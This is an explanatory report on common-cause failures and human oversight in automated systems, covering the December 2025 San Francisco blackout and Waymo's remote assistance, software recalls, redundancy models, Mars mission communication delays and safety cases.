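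Several protections did not depend on what the controller had learned. It trained on a simulator, so its early mistakes could not damage the plant. Engineers then tested it on past operating data before connecting it. Once connected, it worked through the plant's conventional control system, where people could set limits and return to manual control. Those limits still depend on the control system's sensors and software. IEC 61511 requires the trips to be sufficiently independent of that system, and a relief valve can open without software.

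These safeguards are necessary because a successful trial proves little about rare errors. Even if the controller made no dangerous error in 35 days, it could still average as many as one every 12 days. After a year without one, it could still average as many as one every four months. The actual rate is probably much lower, but the trial alone cannot establish that.

A learned controller also changes the first number in a layer-of-protection calculation, the frequency of dangerous faults. If the controller caused one a year instead of one every ten years, the same operator and trip would allow one overfill in 1,000 years on each column, and one in 25 years across forty columns. Returning to one in 250 years would require a trip ten times as reliable, failing once in 1,000 demands.

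The trip must also stay independent when the controller changes. A company may retrain forty controllers and update them over a network. If that network can also alter the trips' settings, one mistaken update could introduce a dangerous action and remove the protection against it.

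## Failures that strike the whole fleet at once

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several machines or safeguards together, as a mistaken update would if it changed forty controllers and their safety trips on the same night. Two other kinds of multiple failure can look similar from a control room. In a cascading failure, one failure causes the next, as when a stalled car blocks the car behind it. In a coincident failure, unrelated faults happen at the same time, as when two haul trucks get punctures on the same morning.

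A company can handle coincidental failures with a few spare machines and staff. It can limit cascades by keeping machines apart, so that one stopped truck doesn't block the rest. A common cause is harder to deal with because it can disable the spares too.

### Why averages hide a shared fault

Suppose every car in a fleet of 3,000 has a one in 1,000 chance each day of a fault that makes it stop. On average, three cars stop each day. If the faults are independent, the daily number stays fairly close to three, and ten or more cars stop on the same day only about once in two and a half years. If the cars share the fault, for example because it is in a map they all download, all 3,000 stop together about once in three years and none stop on the other days, though the average is still three stops a day.

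A recovery crew that can fetch 30 cars a day has ten times the capacity it needs on average, but it would take 100 days to clear the streets after the shared fault.

The company may see no warning in its records. With the shared fault, the fleet has about a 70% chance of going a year without a stop, so it would probably look safer than the fleet with independent faults.

### Two backups with the same weakness

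Backups have the same problem. If two backups each fail one time in a hundred and their failures are unrelated, both should fail together one time in 10,000. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, corrects this estimate for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction β of each backup's failures come from causes that disable both. If each backup fails with probability *p*, then

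chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here βp is the chance of a shared failure, and the rest is the chance of two separate failures at once. If 10% of failures are shared, the result is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both backups fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

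A third identical backup would barely help. If no failures were shared, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million, but if 10% of failures are shared, it is still about one in 1,000.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every backup. Shared failures are also too rare for most companies to measure β, so engineers usually estimate it from checklists of what the backups share, such as a design, power supply or maintenance crew. Values between 1% and 10% are common for hardware.

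If two computers run the same program on the same inputs, a bug that stops one will almost certainly stop the other. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on June 4, 1996, carried two identical units for measuring its motion. Less than a minute into the flight, a number grew too large for the space the program reserved for it, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later, and the uncrewed rocket veered off course and broke up.

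### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes they first ask a remote agent for confirmation and wait for the answer.

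Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the state commission that licenses robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's account. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and for several hours Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
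| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city sends out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
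| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |

829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve about 60 cars.

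Waymo points out that the stops were not all at dark signals, and that some cars may only have been waiting in ordinary traffic. The city counted 42 incidents that evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but thinks its records miss many because its staff were too busy to write them down. Seven of those recorded involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. Neither account separates the harm the cars did from the gridlock the blackout would have caused anyway.

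Emergency services could call a hotline to ask Waymo to move a car. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and remote assistance. This was a common-cause failure of two safeguards, and the city needed the hotline most when the remote agents could not keep up. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five hotline calls without getting effective help.

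The cars handled most of the dark traffic signals well, and each request for confirmation was probably reasonable. The requests became a problem because every car followed the same cautious rule and sent them to the same small group of people. Waymo says it introduced the rule when it had far fewer cars.

The failure then cascaded as some robotaxis blocked others, which Smith saw in pictures of the blackout (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Answering a request from a car at the back of such a queue doesn't help until the car in front has moved. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are often poor, and that this can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents alone.

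### How quickly a surge overwhelms the agents

In the earlier call-centre example, 70 agents who each took a minute to answer could keep up with 3,000 cars that each requested help once an hour. Suppose a blackout hits 800 of those cars and each asks for help every five minutes, while the other 2,200 still ask once an hour. These rates are assumptions, since Waymo has not published its actual figures.

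800 ÷ 5 + 2,200 ÷ 60 ≈ 197 requests a minute

The agents can answer 70 of them, so the backlog grows by 127 a minute.

The wait cannot grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. If agents answer in order of arrival, and each car in the blackout drives for five minutes between requests, the wait levels off at about 14 minutes. At any moment, roughly 550 of the 800 cars in the blackout would be standing still, waiting for an agent, along with about 400 of the other cars, including some in cities where every traffic light works.

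One request per car every five minutes is probably too high for the real blackout, since 829 cars made 7,000 crossings, or only about eight each over the whole day. But the agents in this example would fall behind even if each of the 800 cars sent just over one request every 24 minutes.

### Fewer questions or more staff

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they ask about dead signals less often. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert so staff can act sooner. In the example, if the cars asked at only a tenth as many signals, the total would fall from 197 requests a minute to 53, and 70 agents would be enough.

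This is a sensible first step, but it removes a human check when the streets are unusually chaotic. The loss of safety depends on how often agents told a car to wait when it was about to make a mistake, which Waymo's filing doesn't report. The cars in a region also share the same blackout mark, so if somebody marks the wrong region, every car there may cross more readily.

Critics want more people in reserve. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, says the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail. She and Philip Koopman also want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. San Francisco has asked companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans in exercises with the city. At the March hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco, city supervisor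 Bilal Mahmood said Waymo must be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies". Waymo declined to say at the hearing when it would have more capacity.

To handle all 197 requests a minute, Waymo would need at least 127 more trained agents, available within minutes and idle almost all year. It could reduce the cost by training staff who normally do other work. Unlike the blackout mark, a reserve also helps in emergencies that nobody has written a rule for.

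Smith points out that neither measure helps if the connection fails. An earthquake could easily cut power and mobile networks together, and a lost connection may have stopped more than 100 of Baidu's cars in Wuhan. The cars therefore also need a default that requires no answer from an agent, such as waiting a set time, then leaving the junction and parking. Otherwise, the number of cars a company can safely run depends on how many questions its agents can answer on the worst day.

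### Software recalls that cover every car

The common cause in San Francisco came from outside the cars, but a common cause can also be in their software. Waymo explained its December 2025 school bus recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a rule to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that it was blocking the bus.

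The release was in wide use by mid-September, and the first known incident came on September 22. Waymo identified the fault in October and sent a correction to every car between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault.

Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new, the fleet's earlier miles are weak evidence about its safety around school buses, because different software drove them. Waymo attributes the fault to a single release, which supports the premise that the behaviour was new.

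The Straits Times reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the correction had worked, because most of the known violations came after every car had it. The remote agent's wrong answer in Austin caused one of these violations, and the inquiry is meant to establish what caused the others. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026.

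Shared software also made several cars repeat the same mistake at roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five events on April 19, 2026, in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

In June, Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways, and by June 29 they all had new software. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the cars from its freeways in November after further incidents in construction zones that autumn. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and filed another recall over closed lanes, though it was still developing a fix. It reported no collisions or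 injuries from these events. The new recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

A company can repair every car within weeks with one correction, but if that correction is incomplete, every car will still have part of the fault and the company may believe it has solved the problem.

### Six thousand airliners

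On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent software version. On November 28, it announced that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, needed a fix. European regulators barred them from carrying passengers until they had it.

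On most of the aircraft, engineers reinstalled the previous software version, which took two or three hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By December 1, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed a fix.

The A320 fleet shared a weakness, but radiation would have triggered it in one aircraft at a time. The repair affected thousands of aircraft at once, and airlines had to delay or cancel flights over a busy weekend. They could do this safely because an airliner is safe on the ground. The episode also shows the value of keeping an older software version that is known to work, although returning to it restores any faults that the newer version had corrected.

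### Updating a few machines first

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few machines first and watching them before updating the rest. This works well for faults that appear often. If an update makes one trip in 100 go wrong, a company testing it on a few dozen cars will see the fault within a day.

A trial on a small part of the fleet can easily miss rare faults. Suppose an update causes a dangerous mistake once in a million miles, in a fleet that drives four million miles a week. If 1% of the cars receive it first, they drive 40,000 miles a week and will take an average of 25 weeks to make the mistake once. Once the whole fleet has the update, the mistake will happen about four times a week. A fault that appears only in a blackout may not show up even in a long trial.

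Staged updates also delay corrections. The school bus correction took 12 days to reach every car, and the last of the 12 citations came three days before the rollout finished.

The company can reduce this delay by restricting the fleet first and repairing it later. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by keeping all 3,791 cars away from places and weather with a high risk of such floods. It had not yet finished the permanent correction when it filed the report in May. A restriction like this needs far less testing than new driving software, because it mostly limits where the cars can go. But the company loses business, and the restriction works only for a danger that somebody has already recognised.

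### Different software for the backup

Another remedy is to give the backup different software, so that one bug is less likely to disable both systems. The Space Shuttle's four main computers ran the same program, and the fifth, the backup, ran one written by a different company.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of the tests.

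But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed together. The programmers had made some of the same mistakes, and also different mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

The programmers were students and the program was small, so the factor of ten may not apply to a spacecraft or a car. The experiment is still strong evidence against multiplying the failure rates of two programs just because different people wrote them. Even so, a vote among three of the versions would have been wrong much less often than a typical single version, though the improvement would have been smaller than if the versions had failed independently.

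A company could also run one program on half its cars and a different program on the other half, so that a bug in either would stop only half the fleet. It would then have to test and repair two programs, with half as many miles of driving in which to find the faults in each. Keeping some cars on the previous release is cheaper but protects less, since the two releases share most of their code.

Bayt notes that voting among computers cannot isolate a software fault that they all share. The table lists NASA's three options for such faults alongside rough robotaxi equivalents, which are not part of NASA's rules.

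| NASA's option | In a spacecraft | In a robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the failure | A backup, possibly with different software, fully controls the hazard | A separate, simple program parks the car |
| Recover or repair | The crew or the system restores the software before harm occurs | The car restarts while it stands somewhere safe |
| Accept the risk | Engineers justify an exemption for a phase of flight in which nothing else would work in time | The company justifies the remaining risk and limits where the cars drive |

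For the first option, Bayt warns that different backups also need physical separation. If one conduit carries power to all of them, a single cut disables them all. The same applies to a robotaxi whose main software and parking program both rely on one camera.

A parked car has time to recover, but a car on a freeway may not. Accepting the risk is easier to defend in a spacecraft, where the crew know about it and the exposure may last only minutes, than in a fleet that drives all day among people who never agreed to it.

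## Space habitats, where help from Earth arrives too late

A robotaxi company can send a technician to a stopped car, where the passengers have air to breathe while they wait, but no technician can reach a spacecraft near Mars in time. Asking mission control a question and getting an answer can take 40 minutes, so the crew or the ship's own systems have to deal with anything that would kill the crew sooner.

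### How people on Earth run the space station

The International Space Station depends on more than 80 specialists on the ground at any moment, according to *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, by Parisi, Panontin and colleagues. They watch the station's data, look for faults, plan responses and follow the astronauts' work. They can speak to the crew almost instantly and send commands to the station themselves. *Capability Considerations for Enhancing Safety on Long Duration Crewed Missions*, by Wu and Vera, puts the number at about 60 in normal operation and as many as 150 when a serious fault needs its own team.

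The main control room has 18 positions. Controllers at six of them manage the systems that keep the station and its crew alive, such as power, cooling and life support. Specialists in a back room support twelve of the 18 positions, and engineers elsewhere hold the design and manufacturing records. The station's alarm system distinguishes about 80 types of emergency and 800 types of warning, and ground staff handle most alarms.

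A Mars crew of four to six people would probably have to do much of this work alone. Past faults on Apollo and the station suggest that even a short mission has more than a 10% chance of a safety-critical fault that needs an urgent response.

### What moves to the crew as the delay grows

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so Apollo crews waited roughly three seconds for a reply. Parisi and colleagues expect 5 to 14 seconds on the coming lunar missions, because NASA's network of antennas for distant spacecraft now adds delays. For Mars, the signal takes 3 to 22 minutes each way, depending on where the planets are. Parisi and colleagues reviewed past incidents to work out which jobs the ground could no longer do at each delay.

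| Round-trip delay | Where it applies | What the crew must take over |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Space station | Very little, since the ground can command the station and intervene at once |
| About 3 seconds | Apollo | Piloting |
| 5–10 seconds | Coming lunar missions | Catching their own mistakes during a task |
| 1–5 minutes | Early in a trip to Mars | Some urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes or more | Mars, most of the time | All moment-to-moment control and the first response to unexpected faults |

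No crew has ever flown with a delay much longer than three seconds, so the last three rows are estimates.

An incident from Apollo 16 illustrates the third row. Controllers watching a moonwalk by video noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told his companion to secure them before they snagged. If the signal had taken six seconds each way, the controllers would have seen everything six seconds late and their warning would have taken another six to arrive, so they could not have prevented any mistake that took less than 12 seconds. Snagged straps might only have damaged equipment. Parisi and colleagues suspect that many such small mistakes could add up to something serious, but they say this needs more research.

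### Starting Apollo 13's lunar module

In a more dangerous case, an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 exploded on the way to the Moon in April 1970, and the three astronauts had to use their lunar module as a lifeboat. Flight controllers believed that the last working fuel cell in the main spacecraft would run for only 18 more minutes. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and transfer the navigation data from the main spacecraft's computer, which normally took about 20 minutes by itself.

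Controllers shortened the procedure as they read it out over the radio. The astronauts wrote it down, repeated it back and asked questions about other tasks at the same time. Parisi and colleagues think a delay of 5 to 14 seconds might have been enough to make this exchange break down.

A rough calculation supports them. If the start-up needed 50 confirmations, one after another, a three-second delay would keep the crew waiting for two and a half of their 18 minutes, and a 14-second delay for nearly 12.

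But a modern crew could receive the whole revised procedure as text and would need far fewer confirmations, so the case is better evidence against improvising procedures by voice than against relying on ground control during lunar missions.

### The 2013 cooling failure, moved to Mars

On December 11, 2013, software switched off the pump in one of the space station's two external cooling loops because the ammonia in it was getting too cold. The loops carry away heat by pumping ammonia through radiators. The other loop could not cool everything, so vital equipment was in danger of overheating.

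A controller in Houston immediately began to restart the pump. Others moved equipment to the working loop and chose what to switch off, while the crew carried on with their planned work. After half an hour, the controllers realised that the loop was still too cold despite the restart and began testing the valve that regulates its temperature. Astronauts had to replace the pump module, which took two spacewalks. The response took 12 days of round-the-clock work according to Parisi and colleagues, and 14 according to Wu and Vera.

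Parisi and colleagues then imagined the first two hours of the same failure on a ship bound for Mars, with four people on board and a communication delay of 20 minutes each way. About 30 alarms sound when the loop stops. Two of the crew restart the pump, one doing the work and the other checking it, as mission control would. The other two decide which equipment to switch off. When the loop keeps getting colder, somebody also has to test the valve, but all four are already busy. Mission control would not send commands, because it would not know the ship's current condition.

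The table shows when Earth could help if the crew noticed each problem as quickly as Houston did.

| Minutes after the loop stops | On the ship | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alarms sound and the crew begin the restart | Everything looks normal |
| 20 | The crew are still restarting the pump and switching off equipment | The first alarm arrives |
| 30 | The crew realise that the restart has not solved the problem | Controllers see data from minute 10 |
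| 40 | The earliest advice about the alarms arrives | Controllers see data from minute 20 |
| 50 | The crew test the valve | Controllers learn that the restart has not solved the problem |
| 70 | The earliest advice about the valve arrives | Controllers see data from minute 50 |

Engineers on Earth could still help over the following two weeks by studying the records and planning the repair. But their help would arrive too late for the first hour, when, according to Wu and Vera, the crew most need it.

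The reconstructions of Apollo 13 and the cooling failure are analyses, not trials, and nobody measured how four people would cope. Parisi and colleagues also picked incidents in which quick action by the ground mattered, so their work can't show how often a Mars crew would be overwhelmed. A Mars ship also doesn't have to share the station's weaknesses. If either loop could cool everything vital by itself, the crew could deal with the fault much more calmly, but the ship would need larger pumps and radiators.

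### Autonomy from Earth and autonomy from the crew

NASA already requires deep-space craft to keep their crews alive without help from Earth. Under the rules that Bayt sets out, any function whose loss would be catastrophic must work without communication with Earth. Each programme decides how many emergencies and aborts this covers, but the goal is to cover all of them.

The exception for slow hazards applies when the crew can go home in another spacecraft. This makes sense near the Moon, a few days from Earth, but would help much less on the way to Mars. A ship that has left Earth's neighbourhood usually can't turn straight back, and the journey home may take months, so few faults would be slow enough for the crew to get home first.

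"Autonomous" here means independent of Earth, not necessarily of the crew. An air system that an astronaut has to adjust every hour is autonomous in this sense, but one that mission control adjusts while the crew sleeps is not.

A system that can run without Earth may still depend on the crew, who may be asleep, outside on a spacewalk or unconscious. NASA's *HR-39*, an entry in the agency's handbook for software engineers, defines autonomy only as independence from Earth, but it also recommends that vital systems put themselves in a safe condition without anyone's help if the crew are absent or incapacitated. This is the better rule for hazards such as carbon dioxide, which can confuse people before they realise anything is wrong.

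Applying the same rule to everything would be a mistake, because a machine that never needs people is much harder to build, and astronauts are good at repairs. *Characterizing Self-Sufficiency and Habitability for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Operations* (Zaccarine, 2024) treats the habitat and its crew as a single system that has to manage without outside help for a limited time. Designers can then give each task to the crew or the machine, whichever is better at it, as long as the machine can do the most urgent ones alone.

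### Diagnosing faults in a simulated habitat

Researchers at a NASA-funded institute led by Purdue University study this division of work with HabSim, a computer simulation of a small habitat on the Moon. In *Human-Centered Autonomous Resilient Space Habitats*, Dyke describes an experiment that compares two designs. In one, onboard software diagnoses faults immediately, while in the other, the diagnosis comes from Earth after 15 or 30 minutes. The experiment tests both on damage to the habitat's protective outer layer, first alone and then together with a leak in the cooling system.

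*HabSim*, by Azimi, Lund and colleagues, gives a timed example of how much can happen in 15 minutes. A micrometeorite punctures the habitat and damages its batteries and power converters.

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Software detects the damage |
| 10 seconds | A robot starts to replace the batteries |
| 1 minute 40 seconds | A door closes between the damaged half of the habitat and the other half |
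| 6 minutes 50 seconds | The robot finishes the batteries |
| 12 minutes 40 seconds | The robot finishes repairing the hull |

In this example, the robot finished repairing the hull in less time than the 15 minutes it would have waited for a diagnosis. During that wait, air would have kept escaping, and the life-support system would have used up stored power trying to replace it.

But the simulated software always recognises the damage and the robot always succeeds, in an order the researchers chose beforehand. The example shows the effect of a delay when the diagnosis on board is right, but doesn't test how often it would be right. In *HabSim*, Vaccino, Lund and colleagues (2025) take a step towards more realistic tests by simulating fires many times with random variations, instead of following a single scenario.

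Software could also help operators on Earth cope with the delay by predicting what will happen next. In a demonstration from *HabSim-HMS*, by Krishnan, Zhang and colleagues, a meteorite destroys the habitat's nuclear generator, and an operator on Earth learns of it late. A forecast shows that the battery will run critically low in eight minutes, so the operator turns off the heating. A second forecast shows that the habitat will soon get too cold, so the operator turns the heating back on. The operator then uses the forecasts to compare heating schedules and chooses one.

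This is a sensible approach for the Moon. At Mars, the battery could run critically low 12 minutes before Earth learned about the generator. The researchers also adjusted the forecasting model using data from the same simulator, so its forecasts would probably be less accurate in a real habitat. The software can diagnose 30 kinds of failure, while Dyke's group lists 217 hazardous states for such a habitat.

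### Mock missions with a delay

NASA has also tested how communication delays affect people, using teams on Earth who act as crew and mission control. Vera (2022) summarises several of these studies. Fischer and Mosier found that teams with a delay took significantly longer to repair system failures than teams without one. It made no difference whether they communicated by text or voice. In a study by Rader and colleagues, crews with a delay of 300 seconds or more performed about as well as crews who had no contact with mission control.

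The second result is striking because 300 seconds is a short delay for Mars. Earth could still help with less urgent problems, though. A mock mission can show whether advice arrives in time for an urgent task, but the engineers who worked on the 2013 cooling failure had days to find a solution, and a 40-minute delay matters much less over that period.

Rader and colleagues also warned that in an emergency, crew and controllers can quickly form different views of what is happening. A controller may be answering a question about a fault that has already got worse, and the crew may follow the advice without noticing that it is out of date. An easy way to reduce this risk is to state in every message when its data was recorded.

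These studies may underestimate the problem, because few included faults as complex and urgent as real ones, and participants know that nobody will suffocate. Few tested the delays of 5 to 14 seconds that lunar crews will face, so NASA has little direct evidence about how much those delays will matter.

### Early trials of automated life support

Evidence that software can run life support comes from a 1995 test at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where one person lived for 15 days in an airlock connected to a chamber of growing wheat. The wheat absorbed his carbon dioxide and gave him oxygen, while software monitored the crop's climate and nutrients and raised warnings.

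Two years later, in the 91-day test with four people, machines recycled the air for three of them and wheat did so for the fourth. *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems* (Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) describes the control software, which had three layers. The lowest layer operated the valves, pumps and sensors. The middle layer carried out procedures and, if one failed, switched to another. The top layer planned ahead, for example by scheduling harvests and waste burning to maintain the oxygen supply. If the alternative procedures failed too, the software put the system in a safe state and could make a new plan.

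The same team automated water recycling in a 450-day test and then, from 2000 to 2002, a larger system with more than 200 sensors and actuators.

Some problems that still needed people came from the living components. When the wheat lost nutrients and crops died, people had to plant more and adjust the nutrients by hand. This manual work is a drawback on a long mission, where growing food and recycling air with plants would otherwise save a lot of supplies.

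The team responded by letting people take over part of the system while the rest stayed automated. Someone could clean a filter, for example, while the software kept monitoring flows and warning of problems. This seems better than having only full automation or none, because a small crew can't run everything by hand during a repair.

The trials showed that software can handle routine life support for months. They are weaker evidence about emergencies, because the engineers who intervened had spare parts, colleagues nearby and air to breathe outside the chamber.

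### When the crew of Mir took over

Plans for Mars tend to assume that a crew can take over if automation or the ground can't help. A collision at the Russian space station Mir shows that crew control can go both very badly and very well.

On June 25, 1997, Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control to test a manual alternative to automatic docking. He had two joysticks and a television picture from the cargo ship's camera, which showed Mir against clouds. The ship's radar was off because controllers suspected it had interfered with the picture in an earlier attempt, so he had no direct measurement of distance or speed. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, looked for the cargo ship through the windows but did not see it until very late. It came in too fast and punctured Spektr, one of Mir's modules.

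There was no communication delay between Tsibliyev and the cargo ship, and he was a trained pilot. But he had been in orbit since February, so any practice in a simulator on the ground was more than four months old. In *Collision in Space* (2000), Stephen Ellis of NASA's Ames Research Center noted that NASA had identified stress, fatigue and lack of sleep as contributing factors in the collision. He also pointed to the danger of giving crews difficult tasks when their training is no longer current.

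The same crew then saved the station. They disconnected or cut the cables that ran through Spektr's hatch and sealed off the module before too much air escaped. Spektr's solar panels had supplied much of Mir's power, and the station was soon drifting in the dark. Foale later described estimating its spin by holding his thumb up to the stars. The crew used the thrusters of their docked Soyuz capsule to turn the remaining panels towards the Sun.

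Skill probably explains only part of the difference. A leak is easy to recognise from falling pressure and popping ears, and the remedy is simple. Judging the speed of a distant spacecraft on a screen is much harder, and people do it badly without instruments. A crew that has to take over therefore needs good information as well as authority. On Mir, planners on the ground had removed some of that information.

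### Thrusters that nobody on board could switch off

On July 29, 2021, about three hours after the Russian module Nauka docked with the International Space Station, the module's thrusters fired and turned the whole station. Vladimir Solovyov, flight director of the station's Russian segment, blamed a brief software failure that had triggered a command to move the module away from the station.

Ground controllers used thrusters on another Russian module and a docked cargo ship to resist the turn. Nauka's thrusters eventually stopped, and the controllers had the station back under control within about an hour, with nobody hurt. Zebulon Scoville, the NASA flight director on duty, said afterwards that the station had turned about one and a half times.

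Scoville told The New York Times that neither the crew nor Houston could switch the thrusters off. Nauka took its commands directly from ground stations in Russia, and the space station would not pass over them for more than an hour. So although the space station was only 400 km above the Earth and hundreds of people were available to help, nobody could send the command to shut the thrusters off.

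On a Mars ship, the crew would be the only people who could respond in time, and Bayt's rules give them control of a system when that control could prevent a catastrophe. It has to cover every attached module from the moment it docks, including modules built by other countries. The Nauka incident is also evidence against relying on the crew alone, because a second set of thrusters kept the station under some control by pushing back.

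### AI that people have time to check

NASA has recently begun to give AI models some of the planning that specialists on Earth do. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove about 210 and then 246 metres on Mars along routes planned by Anthropic's model Claude. The model chose the waypoints from pictures and slope data that a spacecraft had collected from orbit. Before sending the commands, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran them through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic, the engineers made only minor changes, one of them because ground-level pictures showed sand ripples more clearly than the model's data did.

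This was a good way to use AI because the engineers had information that the model lacked and the rover could safely wait. A crew with a failing cooling loop would know no more than the software, since both would see the same sensor readings, and might have only minutes to check its diagnosis.

Medical advice is closer to what a Mars crew would need. In 2025 NASA and Google tested an AI assistant for astronauts who can't reach a doctor. Three physicians, one of them an astronaut, graded its answers in three simulated cases, with scores from 74% for pain in the side to 88% for an ankle injury. Three cases are far too few to establish that it is safe. On a Mars mission, the physicians who could catch its mistakes would be on Earth, so the crew would need enough medical training to recognise bad advice themselves.

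An AI assistant would probably be least reliable for the faults that matter most. Wu and Vera describe a 2018 NASA meeting where researchers presented an assistant for pilots. In a test based on a real incident, it had ranked the right explanation first, but the experts who trained it found it hard to think of questions they didn't normally ask. Today's language models are much more capable and cope better with everyday wording, but their developers still can't test them on a fault that nobody has imagined.

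### How much to automate

A small crew can't do without automation, but the US Navy learned how hard it is to replace people when it designed its Littoral Combat Ships for a core crew of 40. Wu and Vera report that this was too few to run the ships safely without overworking people, and the Navy raised the number to 70 in 2016. Crew size wasn't the only problem, since the ships also had faulty engines and poorly trained crews. But planners often set crew sizes by the average workload, which may leave far too few people for an emergency, and a spacecraft on the way to Mars can't take on more crew as the Navy's ships did.

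More automation also takes away the practice that a crew needs when the automation fails, as Bainbridge argued about process plants. The problem is worse in space because a mission to Mars may last more than two years, and no experienced operators can come to relieve the crew.

The best compromise is probably to automate the first response and leave the diagnosis to people. Software can shut a valve, start a backup and switch off equipment within seconds, and engineers can test these actions before launch. If this keeps the ship stable, the crew have time to think and engineers on Earth have time to help. For example, if each question to Earth takes an hour, including 20 minutes for the engineers to work out an answer, the ship must stay stable for at least an hour for the crew to get any advice, and in 12 hours they can get 12 successive answers.

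The crew would still need a record of what the software had done, as the engineers did in the life-support tests, and regular practice at running the systems by hand. But practising on equipment that keeps them alive is also dangerous. The collision at Mir happened during a test of a manual backup, so the crew should do most of their practice on a simulator they carry with them.

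## How a fleet is argued to be safe enough

Engineers can't test a Mars ship by flying the mission first, so they have to argue in advance that the crew will survive. A robotaxi company has a smaller version of this problem each time it changes its software or enters a new city. In both cases, engineers usually write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

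Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Before that, inspectors mostly checked whether a platform met detailed rules. Now its operator has to explain how people could die there and why the safeguards are enough. A safety case suits robotaxis because no rulebook covers everything they can do wrong, but the company seeking approval writes the argument.

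### A small safety case for a remote centre

Suppose a company claims that its remote centre will resolve a stopped vehicle before it endangers anyone. Nobody can test this until the company defines "resolve" and "endangers". It could make the claim testable by saying that, on streets with a limit of 30 mph or less, at least 99% of cars that stop in a traffic lane will be out of the lane within two minutes. The company then splits the claim into subclaims.

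| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car asks for help within five seconds | Logs of requests, compared with position records of all stationary cars | The software registers that the car is blocking a lane | A stationary car that sent no request |
| The request and the answer both get through | Connection tests on every street served | The mobile network has power | A dead spot or a power cut |
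| An agent answers within 30 seconds | Waiting times in the busiest hours, and drills | Cars ask independently of each other | An event that makes hundreds of cars ask at once |
| The advice is right | Agents' answers to test scenes with known solutions | The pictures show what matters | Repeated mistakes on one kind of scene |
| The car can then leave the lane | Logs of what cars did after receiving advice | Steering and brakes work, and the way is clear | A damaged car, or another robotaxi in front |
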